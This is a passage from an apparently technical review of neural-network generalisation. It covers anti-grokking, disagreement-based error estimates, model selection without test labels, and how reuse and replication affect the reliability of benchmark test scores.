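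The network's final test accuracy was only about 80%, and Chou and colleagues note that a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, can reach nearly 98% on MNIST. That comparison is fair only if both models train on 1,000 images. The decline in feature quality is better evidence, but the weights and the training set changed together, so it is unclear which caused the decline.

Chou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a case of epoch-wise double descent with wrong labels. While test accuracy fell, the features got worse, and a new final layer did better on correct labels than the network's own. During the recovery, the features came to match the wrong training labels more closely than the correct ones. The dip in accuracy and these signs all disappeared when they removed the label noise. This helps explain the fall in accuracy but not the recovery, since closer agreement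 with wrong labels shouldn't by itself improve answers on new examples.

### Losing the gain again

In *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) kept training networks after grokking and found that the gain could disappear. They call this decline anti-grokking.

Their main experiment used 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit, and a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. They multiplied the initial weights by eight and trained without weight decay for ten million updates, or two million epochs. Test accuracy rose late, mostly between about 100,000 and a million updates, and then declined. At the end, training accuracy was 99.2% and test accuracy was 50.3%. The decline appeared in the average of ten runs, so it wasn't the result of one unlucky run.

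The same thing happened with other initial weights and on modular addition. This table gives averages over several checkpoints in each period:

| Task | Test accuracy during grokking | Test accuracy afterwards | Training accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, other initial weights | 88.8% | 61.8% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 97% | 68% | 100% |

A language model trained on an artificial network of facts also lost much of its ability to combine facts in new ways, while its training accuracy stayed nearly perfect.

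Softmax collapse can't explain the MNIST result, because Prakash and Martin trained on the squared difference between the scores and the target values, which involves no softmax, and did the calculations in float64. But the experiment uses the kind of setup that Chou and colleagues criticised, with enlarged initial weights and few images. Weight decay made the decline much milder, and keeping the network with the best validation accuracy would have avoided it altogether.

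### Counting outliers in shuffled weights

Prakash and Martin also looked for signs of the decline in the weights, without using any data. They randomly shuffle the entries of one layer's weight matrix W, which has N rows and M columns. This keeps every value but destroys the arrangement produced by training. They then calculate the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N for the shuffled matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions.

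Random matrix theory predicts where those eigenvalues should fall. If the entries are independent with mean zero and variance σ², and the matrix is large, nearly all the eigenvalues lie between

σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

For the first layer of the MNIST network, which connects 784 pixels to 200 units, the predicted eigenvalue range is about 0.24σ² to 2.27σ². Prakash and Martin fit this prediction to the shuffled matrix, allow a small margin for its limited size, and count the eigenvalues above the upper edge. They call these outliers correlation traps.

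In the main MNIST run, the first layer had no outliers at the checkpoints before and during grokking and an average of 7.5 at the end. With weight decay, it ended with two. A larger check over all three layers found about two outliers during grokking and 34 during the decline, so a few outliers don't show that a network has started to get worse.

Several controls tested where the outliers come from. At one late checkpoint, the total number of outliers was 38.2, averaged over 50 shuffles. A nonzero average weight can create an outlier by itself, but subtracting each layer's average lowered the total only to 36.4. Setting the largest weights to zero, one for each outlier, lowered it to 22.8. Prakash and Martin conclude that the outliers don't come from just a few large weights, though the next-largest weights could still account for many of the remaining outliers.

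Another control supports this conclusion. Instead of shuffling each layer's weights, Prakash and Martin drew new ones at random, with replacement, from the layer's own values. The counts hardly changed. The test therefore seems to detect an unusual distribution of weight values that includes some extreme ones. The name "correlation trap" suggests more structure than a shuffled matrix can contain.

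Removing the outliers improved test accuracy. Prakash and Martin trained the final MNIST network for another 3,000 epochs. Test accuracy was 50.8% with ordinary training, 58.9% when they repeatedly adjusted the largest weights, and 64.5% when they repeatedly removed the outliers. Adjusting the largest weights thus gave about 60% of the improvement that removing the outliers did. Even the best result was far below the accuracy that similar networks had reached during grokking, which suggests that much of the damage came from something other than the outliers or was hard to undo.

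Some outliers are harmless or even useful. Prakash and Martin find the influential ones by feeding random inputs to the network and measuring how much its output probabilities change when they remove each outlier. In the three kinds of network, this change had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.90 with the change in test error. The method can identify outliers worth checking, but determining whether removing one helps requires labelled data.

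They also found many outliers in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models whose weights OpenAI has released. They didn't test whether removing the outliers changes the models' performance, and there is no evidence that these models went through grokking and then declined. Large models may have unusual weight values for other reasons, so the number of outliers alone doesn't show overfitting.

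### Does this happen in ordinary training?

Most of these experiments combine several unusual conditions, such as barely enough data, a simple hidden rule, enlarged initial weights or no weight decay. Numerical failure may also occur under somewhat more ordinary conditions. Liu and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation and found that the probability assigned to wrong classes stopped shrinking quickly before the loss spiked. In a ResNet18, this probability kept shrinking and no spikes occurred. Barron and colleagues say that margins large enough to cause the failure are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

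Even when grokking happens, it takes a lot of energy. In *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency*, Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2026) trained networks on modular addition and MNIST for up to 20,000 epochs. They measured efficiency as the average of training and test accuracy divided by the total energy used so far, and reported that it kept falling, with no noticeable rise when test accuracy jumped.

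Grokking can't leave efficiency literally unchanged if the jump in test accuracy is large and sudden. If each epoch uses the same energy, the 100 epochs after epoch 10,000 add only 1% to the total. A rise in test accuracy from near zero to near 100% would almost double the average accuracy, and so the efficiency. The rise would be invisible on a graph that starts in the first epochs, when efficiency is thousands of times higher. The result therefore shows only that the late epochs add little accuracy for the energy they use.

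These runs also don't show that long training is enough. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher switched on a method they call Orthograd at a randomly chosen epoch after 5,000, and the jumps came 39 to 77 epochs later, on average. In places they describe the method as adding large constants to the loss, which differs from Prieto and colleagues' ⊥Grad and wouldn't change the gradient in exact arithmetic. Their MNIST network also had an accuracy of only 30–50% between epochs 50 and 150, whereas networks of that type usually pass 98% within a few epochs.

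A medical study comes closer to everyday practice. In *Training Beyond Convergence*, Barakat, Salah and colleagues (2026) trained a standard network to outline gliomas, a type of brain tumour, by classifying each point in three-dimensional scans from sub-Saharan Africa. They trained it on 55 scans for either 200 epochs (about six hours) or 3,500 epochs (about five days) and compared the results on 35 other scans. The Dice score measures how well the predicted region overlaps with the one experts drew, and 1 is a perfect match.

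| Region | 200 epochs | 3,500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 0.866 | 0.902 |
| Tumour core | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| Whole tumour | 0.923 | 0.922 |

Barakat and colleagues describe the gains in the first two regions as grokking. But the shorter run was already accurate, and two final scores can't show a long plateau followed by a jump. They did only one run of each length, and the learning rate also differed, falling to zero in the short run but never below 0.0001 in the long one. When they scored each separate piece of tumour, the mean for enhancing tumour rose by 0.039, but with 35 scans the standard error of each mean is about 0.04. Comparing the same scans in both runs should reduce that uncertainty, but they report no such test. The longer schedule may well have helped with two of the regions, but ordinary gradual improvement would explain that equally well.

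## Judging a fitted classifier without test labels

Suppose someone has several classifiers that all fit the training set perfectly and wants to keep the best one. Training accuracy can't rank them, because it is the same for all. Training loss is little help either, since a network can lower it just by inflating its scores. A labelled test set would settle the question, but labels can be expensive, slow to arrive or as unreliable as those in the training set. Unlabelled examples are usually easier to get. (Prakash and Martin's shuffled-weight test needs no examples at all, but it looks for signs of damage and doesn't estimate the error.)

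### Counting disagreements

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, estimated test error from unlabelled images. They trained the same network twice on the same training set, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the examples. They then ran both networks on new images. The share of images on which the two networks gave different answers was close to the test error of either network.

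Nothing in the arithmetic requires this. Two networks that each have a 10% test error could disagree on 0% of the images, if they make identical mistakes, or on 20%, if they never fail on the same image. Nakkiran and Bansal had already found that disagreement nearly equals test error when the two networks have separate training sets. Networks that share a training set might be expected to agree much more, but they agreed only slightly more. These are averages over 100 ResNet18s, each trained on 10,000 images:

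| Dataset | What differed between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Training images and starting weights | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Starting weights only | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Order of the images only | 67.9% | 58.8% |

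With a shared training set, the estimate was about 3 percentage points too low on CIFAR-10 and 9 points too low on CIFAR-100. An estimate from a single pair of networks is also noisier than these averages. In one set of CIFAR-10 runs, single-pair estimates differed from the test error by an average of 11% of that error, or about one point for a network with a 10% error. Averaging the estimates from four pairs reduced the difference to 3%.

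Choosing between networks requires only ranking them correctly. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different widths, learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. Ranking by the disagreement between two networks trained on the same images gave the right order in roughly 90% of comparisons. This was partly because networks trained with randomly altered images differed greatly from those trained without them. Within either group, the figure was about 80–90%.

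### Why disagreement can equal error

If we train a very large number of networks, and 80% of them classify an image as "cat" and 20% as "dog", we can treat those shares as the group's probabilities. The group is calibrated if 80% of all images with this split actually show cats.

Two networks picked at random then disagree on such an image with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Of these images, 80% show cats, which 20% of the networks get wrong, and 20% show dogs, which 80% of the networks get wrong, so the average error is 0.32, the same as the average disagreement. If the group is calibrated, the true label is distributed like the prediction of one more network, so a network is as likely to be wrong as to disagree with another network. Jiang and colleagues proved this for any number of classes, and showed that average disagreement and average test error can't differ by more than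 a measure of the group's calibration error.

Single networks are often overconfident, but groups of them tend to be better calibrated. In the CIFAR-10 runs where only the starting weights differed, the calibration measure was 0.098 and the actual difference was 0.030, so the bound held but was loose. The equality also fits Attri and Guth's networks trained on random labels, which disagree with each other about 90% of the time and are wrong about as often.

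### Networks that agree on the wrong answer

The argument fails if the group isn't calibrated on the new data. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of networks on one style of picture and tested them on others. All the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, and every style had the same seven classes.

| Trained on | Tested on | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | Photographs | 13.6% | 13.3% |
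| Art | Sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

Based on the 21% figure alone, one would expect the network to classify about four in five cartoons correctly, but it classifies only one in three correctly. Both networks had presumably learned the same features of photographs, which misled them in the same way on cartoons. This shared error can't be detected from the unlabelled cartoons.

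Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the method is circular, because checking whether a group of networks is calibrated on new data requires labels, and anyone who has those labels can measure the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper. Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. It was worse still on a test set that added downscaled ImageNet images. The theoretical guarantee is therefore weakest where disagreement is high, which is where a user most needs it.

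Even so, test error rose almost linearly with disagreement in the same experiment. Kirsch and Gal concluded that calibration doesn't explain this. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) cites a related finding by Baek and colleagues, that agreement on shifted data can rise linearly with agreement on ordinary data across many kinds of shift. The pattern seems more dependable than the explanation for it, though the cartoon result shows that the pattern can fail badly.

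Disagreement can also give a guaranteed upper limit on the error if one of the two classifiers already has one. Whenever a network is wrong, either a second classifier is wrong too or the two disagree. Hence

error of the network ≤ error of the second classifier + disagreement

If theory guarantees that a second classifier's error is at most 12%, and it disagrees with the network on 5% of inputs, the network's error is at most 17%, plus a margin for the limited sample. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) builds such guarantees from substitute models that are easier to analyse. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) uses networks trained on part of the labelled data as these substitutes. The limits are safe but may be far above the true error, and they require unlabelled inputs from the same source as the data behind the guarantee.

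### Stored and expressed information

A classifier can fit every wrong label in its training data and still predict well. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou distinguishes the information a trained classifier stores about its training labels from the information about the training sample that appears in its predictions on new inputs.

The paper's main example is an artificial task with two classes. Each input is a number from 0 to 7 followed by 16 random binary digits unrelated to the label. The correct label is 1 for numbers from 4 upwards and 0 otherwise, but 20% of the labels are flipped for even numbers and 10% for odd ones. The best possible classifier therefore has an error of 15% on labels with the same noise.

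Stored information is what the trained classifier reveals about the training labels beyond what the training inputs reveal. In this task the noise amounts to 0.595 bits per label, or about 2,437 bits for 4,096 examples. Any classifier that fits every training label stores all of this information, because running the classifier on the training inputs recovers the labels, including the wrong ones. The amount is the same for all such classifiers, good or bad, so we can't use it to rank them.

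To define expressed information, fix one new input and imagine retraining the classifier many times, each time on a fresh training sample. If the less common answer appears with probability π, the expressed information at that input is

V = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π)

It is zero if every sample leads to the same answer, 0.47 bits if one sample in ten changes the answer, and one bit if the answers split evenly. Nikolaou averaged V over new inputs for five learning methods:

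| Method | Training error | Expressed information (bits) | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise and smooth | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.001 | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.001 | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full decision tree | 0.001 | 0.660 | 0.131 |

(The training error isn't exactly zero because a few training inputs were identical but had conflicting labels.)

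Nikolaou constructed the "memorise and smooth" method for this purpose. For any input in the training set, it looks up the stored label. For other inputs, it takes a majority vote among training examples with the same number from 0 to 7, so a single wrong label rarely affects the result. The nearest-neighbour rule copies one stored label each time, even if that label is wrong. A random forest averages many decision trees, which smooths out most of the noise that each tree memorised.

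In gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one round at a time, expressed information also rose with excess error as training continued. Excess error rose from its minimum of 0.011 at round 15 to 0.050 by round 200, while expressed information rose from 0.09 to 0.35 bits.

The example also shows that disagreement can greatly underestimate test error. Two random forests trained on separate samples disagreed on 1.4% of new inputs, but their test error on noisy labels was 15.4%. Nearly all of that error came from inputs that both forests classified correctly but whose test labels were wrong. For the nearest-neighbour rule, disagreement was 29.5% and test error was 27.3%. Disagreement therefore reflects excess error when a method averages out label noise, and is close to total error when a method reproduces the noise. On datasets with few wrong labels, excess error and total error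 are nearly the same.

### Choosing the steadiest candidate

Nikolaou's rule for choosing between classifiers is to pick the one with the lowest expressed information. To apply it, one splits the training data into two halves, trains each candidate once on each half, and compares its two versions on unlabelled inputs. With only two versions, the candidate with the lowest expressed information is the one whose versions disagree least.

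The halves must not overlap. Otherwise both versions may fit the same wrong label and agree because of it, which hides the effect the method is meant to measure.

The main test used 15 real datasets of at most 2,000 examples each, with three kinds of added label noise and five repetitions, for 225 cases. All six candidates were flexible enough to interpolate, and one was a small neural network. Nikolaou scored each selection method by its regret, which is the test error of the chosen candidate minus that of the best candidate, both measured on correct labels. Holdout validation trains on 80% of the data and compares candidates on the rest. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts, trains five times, leaving out a different part each time, and averages the errors on the left-out parts.

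| Selection method | Mean regret (points) | Best candidate chosen | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout validation | 1.36 | 156 of 225 | 1.00 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 0.98 | 164 of 225 | 1.24 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.56 | 177 of 225 | 4.99 |
| Least disagreement between halves | 0.55 | 181 of 225 | 1.25 |

The disagreement rule had 60% less regret than holdout validation and matched the regret of five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the compute. Repeating it with three different splits lowered the regret to 0.31 points and used about two thirds of the compute of five-fold cross-validation.

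The absolute gain over holdout validation is 0.8 points. All four methods did far better than a random choice, which had a regret of 8.5 points. The validation labels were also as noisy as the training labels, which handicaps any method that depends on them. Nikolaou hasn't tested the rule on large deep networks or used it to decide when to stop training.

### Steady but wrong

A low V shows that a classifier's answers don't depend much on its training sample, but they may still be wrong. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same label has a V of zero. Suppose the more likely label at some input has a probability of 0.8. Choosing the other label raises the expected error there by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A classifier that chooses it for one training sample in ten has an excess error of 0.06 at that input, and one that chooses it for nine in ten has an excess error of 0.54, but both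 have a V of 0.47 bits.

This makes the rule unsafe when some candidates underfit, meaning they are too rigid to capture the true pattern. When Nikolaou widened the choice to 19 candidates, including rigid ones, the rule's regret rose to 7.5 points, compared with 2.0 for five-fold cross-validation. Discarding every candidate that didn't fit the training set lowered the regret only to 4.6 points. With noisy labels, this filter removed the best candidate in 85% of cases because that candidate didn't fit the training set. The same weakness could affect a choice between epochs, since a network early in training may give steady answers simply because it has learned little.

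One-sided label noise is the other weak point. Suppose 30% of the examples in class 0 are labelled 1, but all examples in class 1 are labelled correctly. A classifier that learns these labels well will predict 1 whenever the true probability of class 1 is above about 29%, instead of 50%. All good learners shift their boundary in the same way, so they agree in the region where they are wrong, and neither disagreement between them nor validation on labels with the same noise can detect the error. In the cases where the noise rate differed between classes, the disagreement rule had a regret of 1.21 points, compared with 1.00 for five-fold cross-validation and 2.18 for holdout validation.

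### Warning of a loss before it happens

These methods all compare existing classifiers. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, asked whether measurements made during training can be used to predict that accuracy on shifted data is about to fall behind.

Monin trained small convolutional networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Each training image had a coloured pixel in one corner that showed which group the digit belonged to. The shifted images were the same digits without the pixel. In many runs, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together, then separated as the network came to rely on the pixel. Monin dated the loss of accuracy on the shifted images from when the difference passed five percentage points and stayed above that for most of the next 90 updates.

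Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then predicted whether this moment would come within the next 200 updates. Its inputs were nine quantities from training, summarised over the previous 100 updates, including the loss, the size of the weights and the network's average confidence. The test set had equal numbers of "soon" and "not soon" cases, so guessing would be right half the time.

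| Inputs to the predictor | Accuracy on new convolutional runs | Accuracy on fully connected networks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates only | 50% | 50% |
| All nine quantities | 74% | 58% |
| Confidence and entropy | 66% | 65% |
| Weights and gradients | 65% | 38% |

The first row rules out the simple explanation that the loss tends to come at a typical point in training. The last column shows how well a predictor fitted to convolutional networks worked on a different design without refitting. Measurements of weights and gradients did worse than guessing on the new design, probably because their usual sizes depend on the design. Confidence and entropy (a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes) mean the same thing in any classifier, and they worked almost as well on the new design as on the original one.

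Recent history mattered more than current values. In convolutional runs where accuracy never separated, the full predictor gave false warnings about 3% of the time, compared with 75–82% for a version that used only current values. The false-warning rate for fully connected networks is unknown because all of those runs lost accuracy.

Monin needed labelled images without the pixel to find when each run lost accuracy. The predictor therefore depends on labels from the shifted data, although it doesn't use them when it gives a warning. Monin also left out runs that lost accuracy too early to provide enough history. The pixel matched the label perfectly, and the shift was known in advance. A hospital that doesn't know how next year's scans will differ couldn't build this predictor in the same way.

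## How far a reported test score can be trusted

Disagreement, expressed information and similar measures are substitutes for a labelled test set. The score on a labelled test set is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on new data of the same kind, provided nobody has used the set to make any choice. The size of the train-test gap doesn't affect this, because training accuracy isn't used in the calculation. If one network has 100% training accuracy and another has 92%, and each classifies 9,100 of 10,000 untouched test images correctly, the estimate is 91% for both, with the same uncertainty.

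"Unbiased" means that the scores would average out to the true accuracy over many such test sets. Any single score can still be off by chance. It can also be misleading if someone chose the network by its test score, if the training set contains copies of test examples, if some test labels are wrong, or if people use the classifier on data unlike the test data.

### Chance errors with 10,000 test images

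If a network's true accuracy is a, its score on n independent test images has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). At 90% accuracy and 10,000 images this is 0.3 points, so about 95% of scores fall within 0.6 points of the true accuracy. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that holds whatever the true accuracy is. For one network fixed in advance, the chance that the score misses the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For K networks, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is at most K times as large. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for ε gives

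ε = √(ln(2K/0.05) / (2n))

| Test images | Standard error at 90% accuracy | 95% bound, one fixed network | 95% bound, best of 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 4.3 points | 6.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 50,000 | 0.1 points | 0.6 points | 1.0 points |

The bound grows slowly with K because K is inside a logarithm. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) says there is little cause for concern with 10,000 or more test examples, as long as the experimenter designs all the models before testing any of them.

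### Picking the best of 350 checkpoints

Suppose someone trains a network for 350 epochs, saves a checkpoint after each, and reports the one with the highest test accuracy. Even if every checkpoint has a true accuracy of 90%, some will score above 90% on the test set by chance, and the highest of those scores is the one reported. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the test error of a model chosen this way understates its true error, sometimes substantially.

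The 2.2-point bound still covers this case. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives the general rule that the formula holds for any list of K models drawn up without using the test set. The checkpoints of a single run qualify because the test images are used only to choose among them, not to train them.

The typical inflation is much smaller than the bound, because checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes. If a test set happens to be easy, all of them score too high together, and choosing among them adds nothing to that error. Their scores differ only through images that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong. If any two checkpoints differ in this way on a share d of the test images, the best of 350 scores too high by about 2.9 × √(d/2n) on average:

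| Share of images on which two checkpoints differ | Average inflation with 10,000 images |
|---|---|
| 18% (unrelated mistakes) | 0.9 points |
| 5% | 0.5 points |
| 2% | 0.3 points |
| 0.5% | 0.15 points |

This calculation treats all checkpoints as equally accurate and all pairs of checkpoints as equally similar. In a real run, neighbouring checkpoints late in training may be almost identical, which would lower the inflation further.

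Choosing the checkpoint by its validation score and testing only that checkpoint keeps the selection from inflating the test score, so the 1.4-point bound for a single network applies again. The chosen checkpoint's validation score is still inflated. Setting aside a validation set also leaves less data for training, and selecting on it sometimes leads to a slightly worse choice. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for a series of benchmark challenges, so that each one can become a validation set after its round.

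### When earlier scores guide later models

Researchers usually use one model's test score to design the next, rather than picking from a fixed list of models. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that the models then depend on the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly, even if the test examples stay hidden.

In an invented example, 1,000 programs guess at random on a two-class test set of 10,000 images, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. The best of them scores about 51.6%. If we reverse the answers of every program that scored below 50% and let all 1,000 vote on each image, the vote scores about 60% on this test set and 50% on any other. For 1,001 models designed in advance, the formula would limit the error to 2.3 points. The vote's error of about 10 points exceeds this limit because its design depends on the other programs' test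 scores.

How far a reported score can be trusted depends partly on how much ordinary research habits inflate it. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* lists several such habits. For example, the official PyTorch example code for ImageNet measures accuracy on the validation images after every epoch and keeps the best checkpoint. The reported score usually comes from those same images, because the labels of the official test set aren't public.

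The study trained 36,000 models on five datasets to measure the effect. For each of the eight network designs tested on each dataset, it drew 30 random combinations of settings such as learning rate, training length and random seed. It then compared the combination that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set, and repeated this 30 times with new data splits. The ranges cover the eight designs.

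| Dataset | Examples in total | Extra test accuracy from choosing by the test set | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.08–0.18 points | 0.21–0.29 points |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.20–0.85 points | 0.76–0.97 points |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4,076 | 0.99–1.58 points | 1.21–1.41 points |
| MNIST-1D (digits turned into signals) | 4,000 | 0.72–1.56 points | 1.76–2.54 points |
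| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 2,767 | 1.26–2.81 points | 1.75–2.73 points |

Choosing settings by their test-set scores inflates the reported score by a tenth or two of a point on CIFAR-10. On the small language datasets, the inflation is often more than a point, enough to make an ordinary method look like an advance. When the study tested the chosen CIFAR-10 settings on 2,000 independent images, the advantage of choosing by the test set could not be distinguished from noise.

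The order of the designs hardly changed when all of them were tuned by the same rule. The ranking stayed the same on three datasets, and on the other two a single pair of nearly equal neighbours swapped places. But when a design tuned on the test set was compared with rivals tuned on a validation set, 18 of the 40 designs overtook a rival. A reader comparing two papers therefore needs to know how each chose its settings. Because the experiment used random search, in which no setting depends on earlier scores, it doesn't show what years of deliberate refinement might do.

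Choosing a setting by its validation score has a milder version of the same weakness, because the best score may also be due to luck. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed earlier tuning experiments to find cases where further search led to a setting that did worse on new data. This did not happen in about 60% of the runs.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019 researchers had been testing models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They then tested published models on the new images without changing the models.

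| Dataset | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

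Every model lost accuracy on the new images, by roughly 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance can't explain this, because with 10,000 images the probability of a score moving by more than two points by chance is below 1 in 10,000. The remaining explanations are overfitting to the old test images or a difference between the old and new images.

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images. If overfitting were the cause of the drop, they should have lost the most, because they followed the longest series of choices made on the same test set. The models ranked almost the same on the new images as on the old ones, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones.

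The slopes depend partly on the scale, though. Counted in mistakes, the best CIFAR-10 network's error nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of random features didn't quite double. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that avoids this ambiguity. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each network has a skill s. Its accuracy is then

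Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) should fall by the same amount for every network. For the seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's main results, it falls by between 0.42 and 0.47, so a uniform increase in difficulty fits well. Recht and colleagues caution that their data can't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by a similar amount.

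### Why the new ImageNet images were harder

Researchers disagreed about the cause of the ImageNet drop. Both the original project and the replication showed candidate photographs to paid online workers, who selected those that matched a given class. The selection frequency of a photograph is the share of workers who selected it. Recht and colleagues collected candidates from Flickr and sampled them to match the selection frequencies of the original images. Accuracy on this sample was 12 points lower than on the original test set. When they instead took the ten most often selected candidates for each class, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original. This choice, which looks like a detail of data cleaning, changed the score by 14 points.

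Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the matching had gone wrong. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The unfiltered Flickr pool also contained many more unclear photographs than ImageNet, whose creators had already removed most of theirs. Among images that eight workers in ten selected, those from Flickr were therefore more likely to be unclear ones selected that often by chance. In a simplified version of the argument, with a symmetric pool and n workers per image, a share 4/(n + 4) of the new test set still resembles the unfiltered pool, which is 29% with ten workers and 9% with 40.

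Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the new ones had scored slightly higher in the first measurement. After correcting for measurement noise, they could not explain about 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop.

A later explanation is that some photographs show several things, so more than one label can be valid. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) tested 315 networks and found drops of roughly 6 to 14 points when only the official label counted as correct. When any valid label counted, the drops ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 networks lost less than one point. About 48% of the new images there had more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the old ones. But the extra labels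 for the two sets came from separate projects, which may have differed in how readily they added a label. An earlier study that checked 1,000 images from each set put the figures at 34% and 30%, which makes the size of the effect less certain.

The two explanations may overlap, since workers could be less likely to select a cluttered photograph. Under both, most of the drop comes from the new images and not from overuse of the old ones. "Data of the same kind" is therefore a narrow category. An 83% score could be accurate for the original collection and still be 11 points too high for photographs from the same website that workers had judged in nearly the same way.

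### Tests where the data did not change

Measuring the effect of reusing a test set, separate from other effects, requires new examples from the same source as the old ones. Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions, routinely creates them by splitting each test set at random into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner.

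Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private test scores in 120 competitions. They looked most closely at the 34 that used accuracy (one had over 35,000 submissions). In most of these, the average difference was within two points and as likely to be negative as positive. The five competitions with larger differences had unusual test sets: one wasn't split randomly, one came from only seven people, and three had a public or private part of between 90 and 209 examples. In the four most popular accuracy competitions, any overfitting among the top tenth of submissions was at most about one point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting.

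A private test set decides the prize in a Kaggle contest, so contestants have a reason not to tune their models too heavily to the public score. Academic researchers usually publish the public score itself, so the Kaggle result may somewhat understate how much they overfit to the test set.

MNIST offered a rare test of academic habits. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits in the 1990s but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the missing 50,000 from the original archive. They then trained a range of classifiers and compared error rates on the two sets:

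| Classifier | Official 10,000 digits | Lost 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (k = 3) | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 (an early convolutional network) | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

After 25 years of reuse, the official test set understated the error by between 0.1 and 0.4 points. The models ranked almost the same on both sets, and the best model stayed the best. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapped places, but their scores were too close to separate them on either set. Overuse may not explain all of this small gap, because nearly half of the official test digits were written by just 48 people with unusually clear handwriting, while the lost digits came from many more writers.

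*HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for recognising activities such as walking from body sensors, states that researchers in that field often keep or drop parts of a design based on the same average score they later report. According to the paper, no known earlier study had measured the resulting overfitting in that field.

### Why rankings outlast scores

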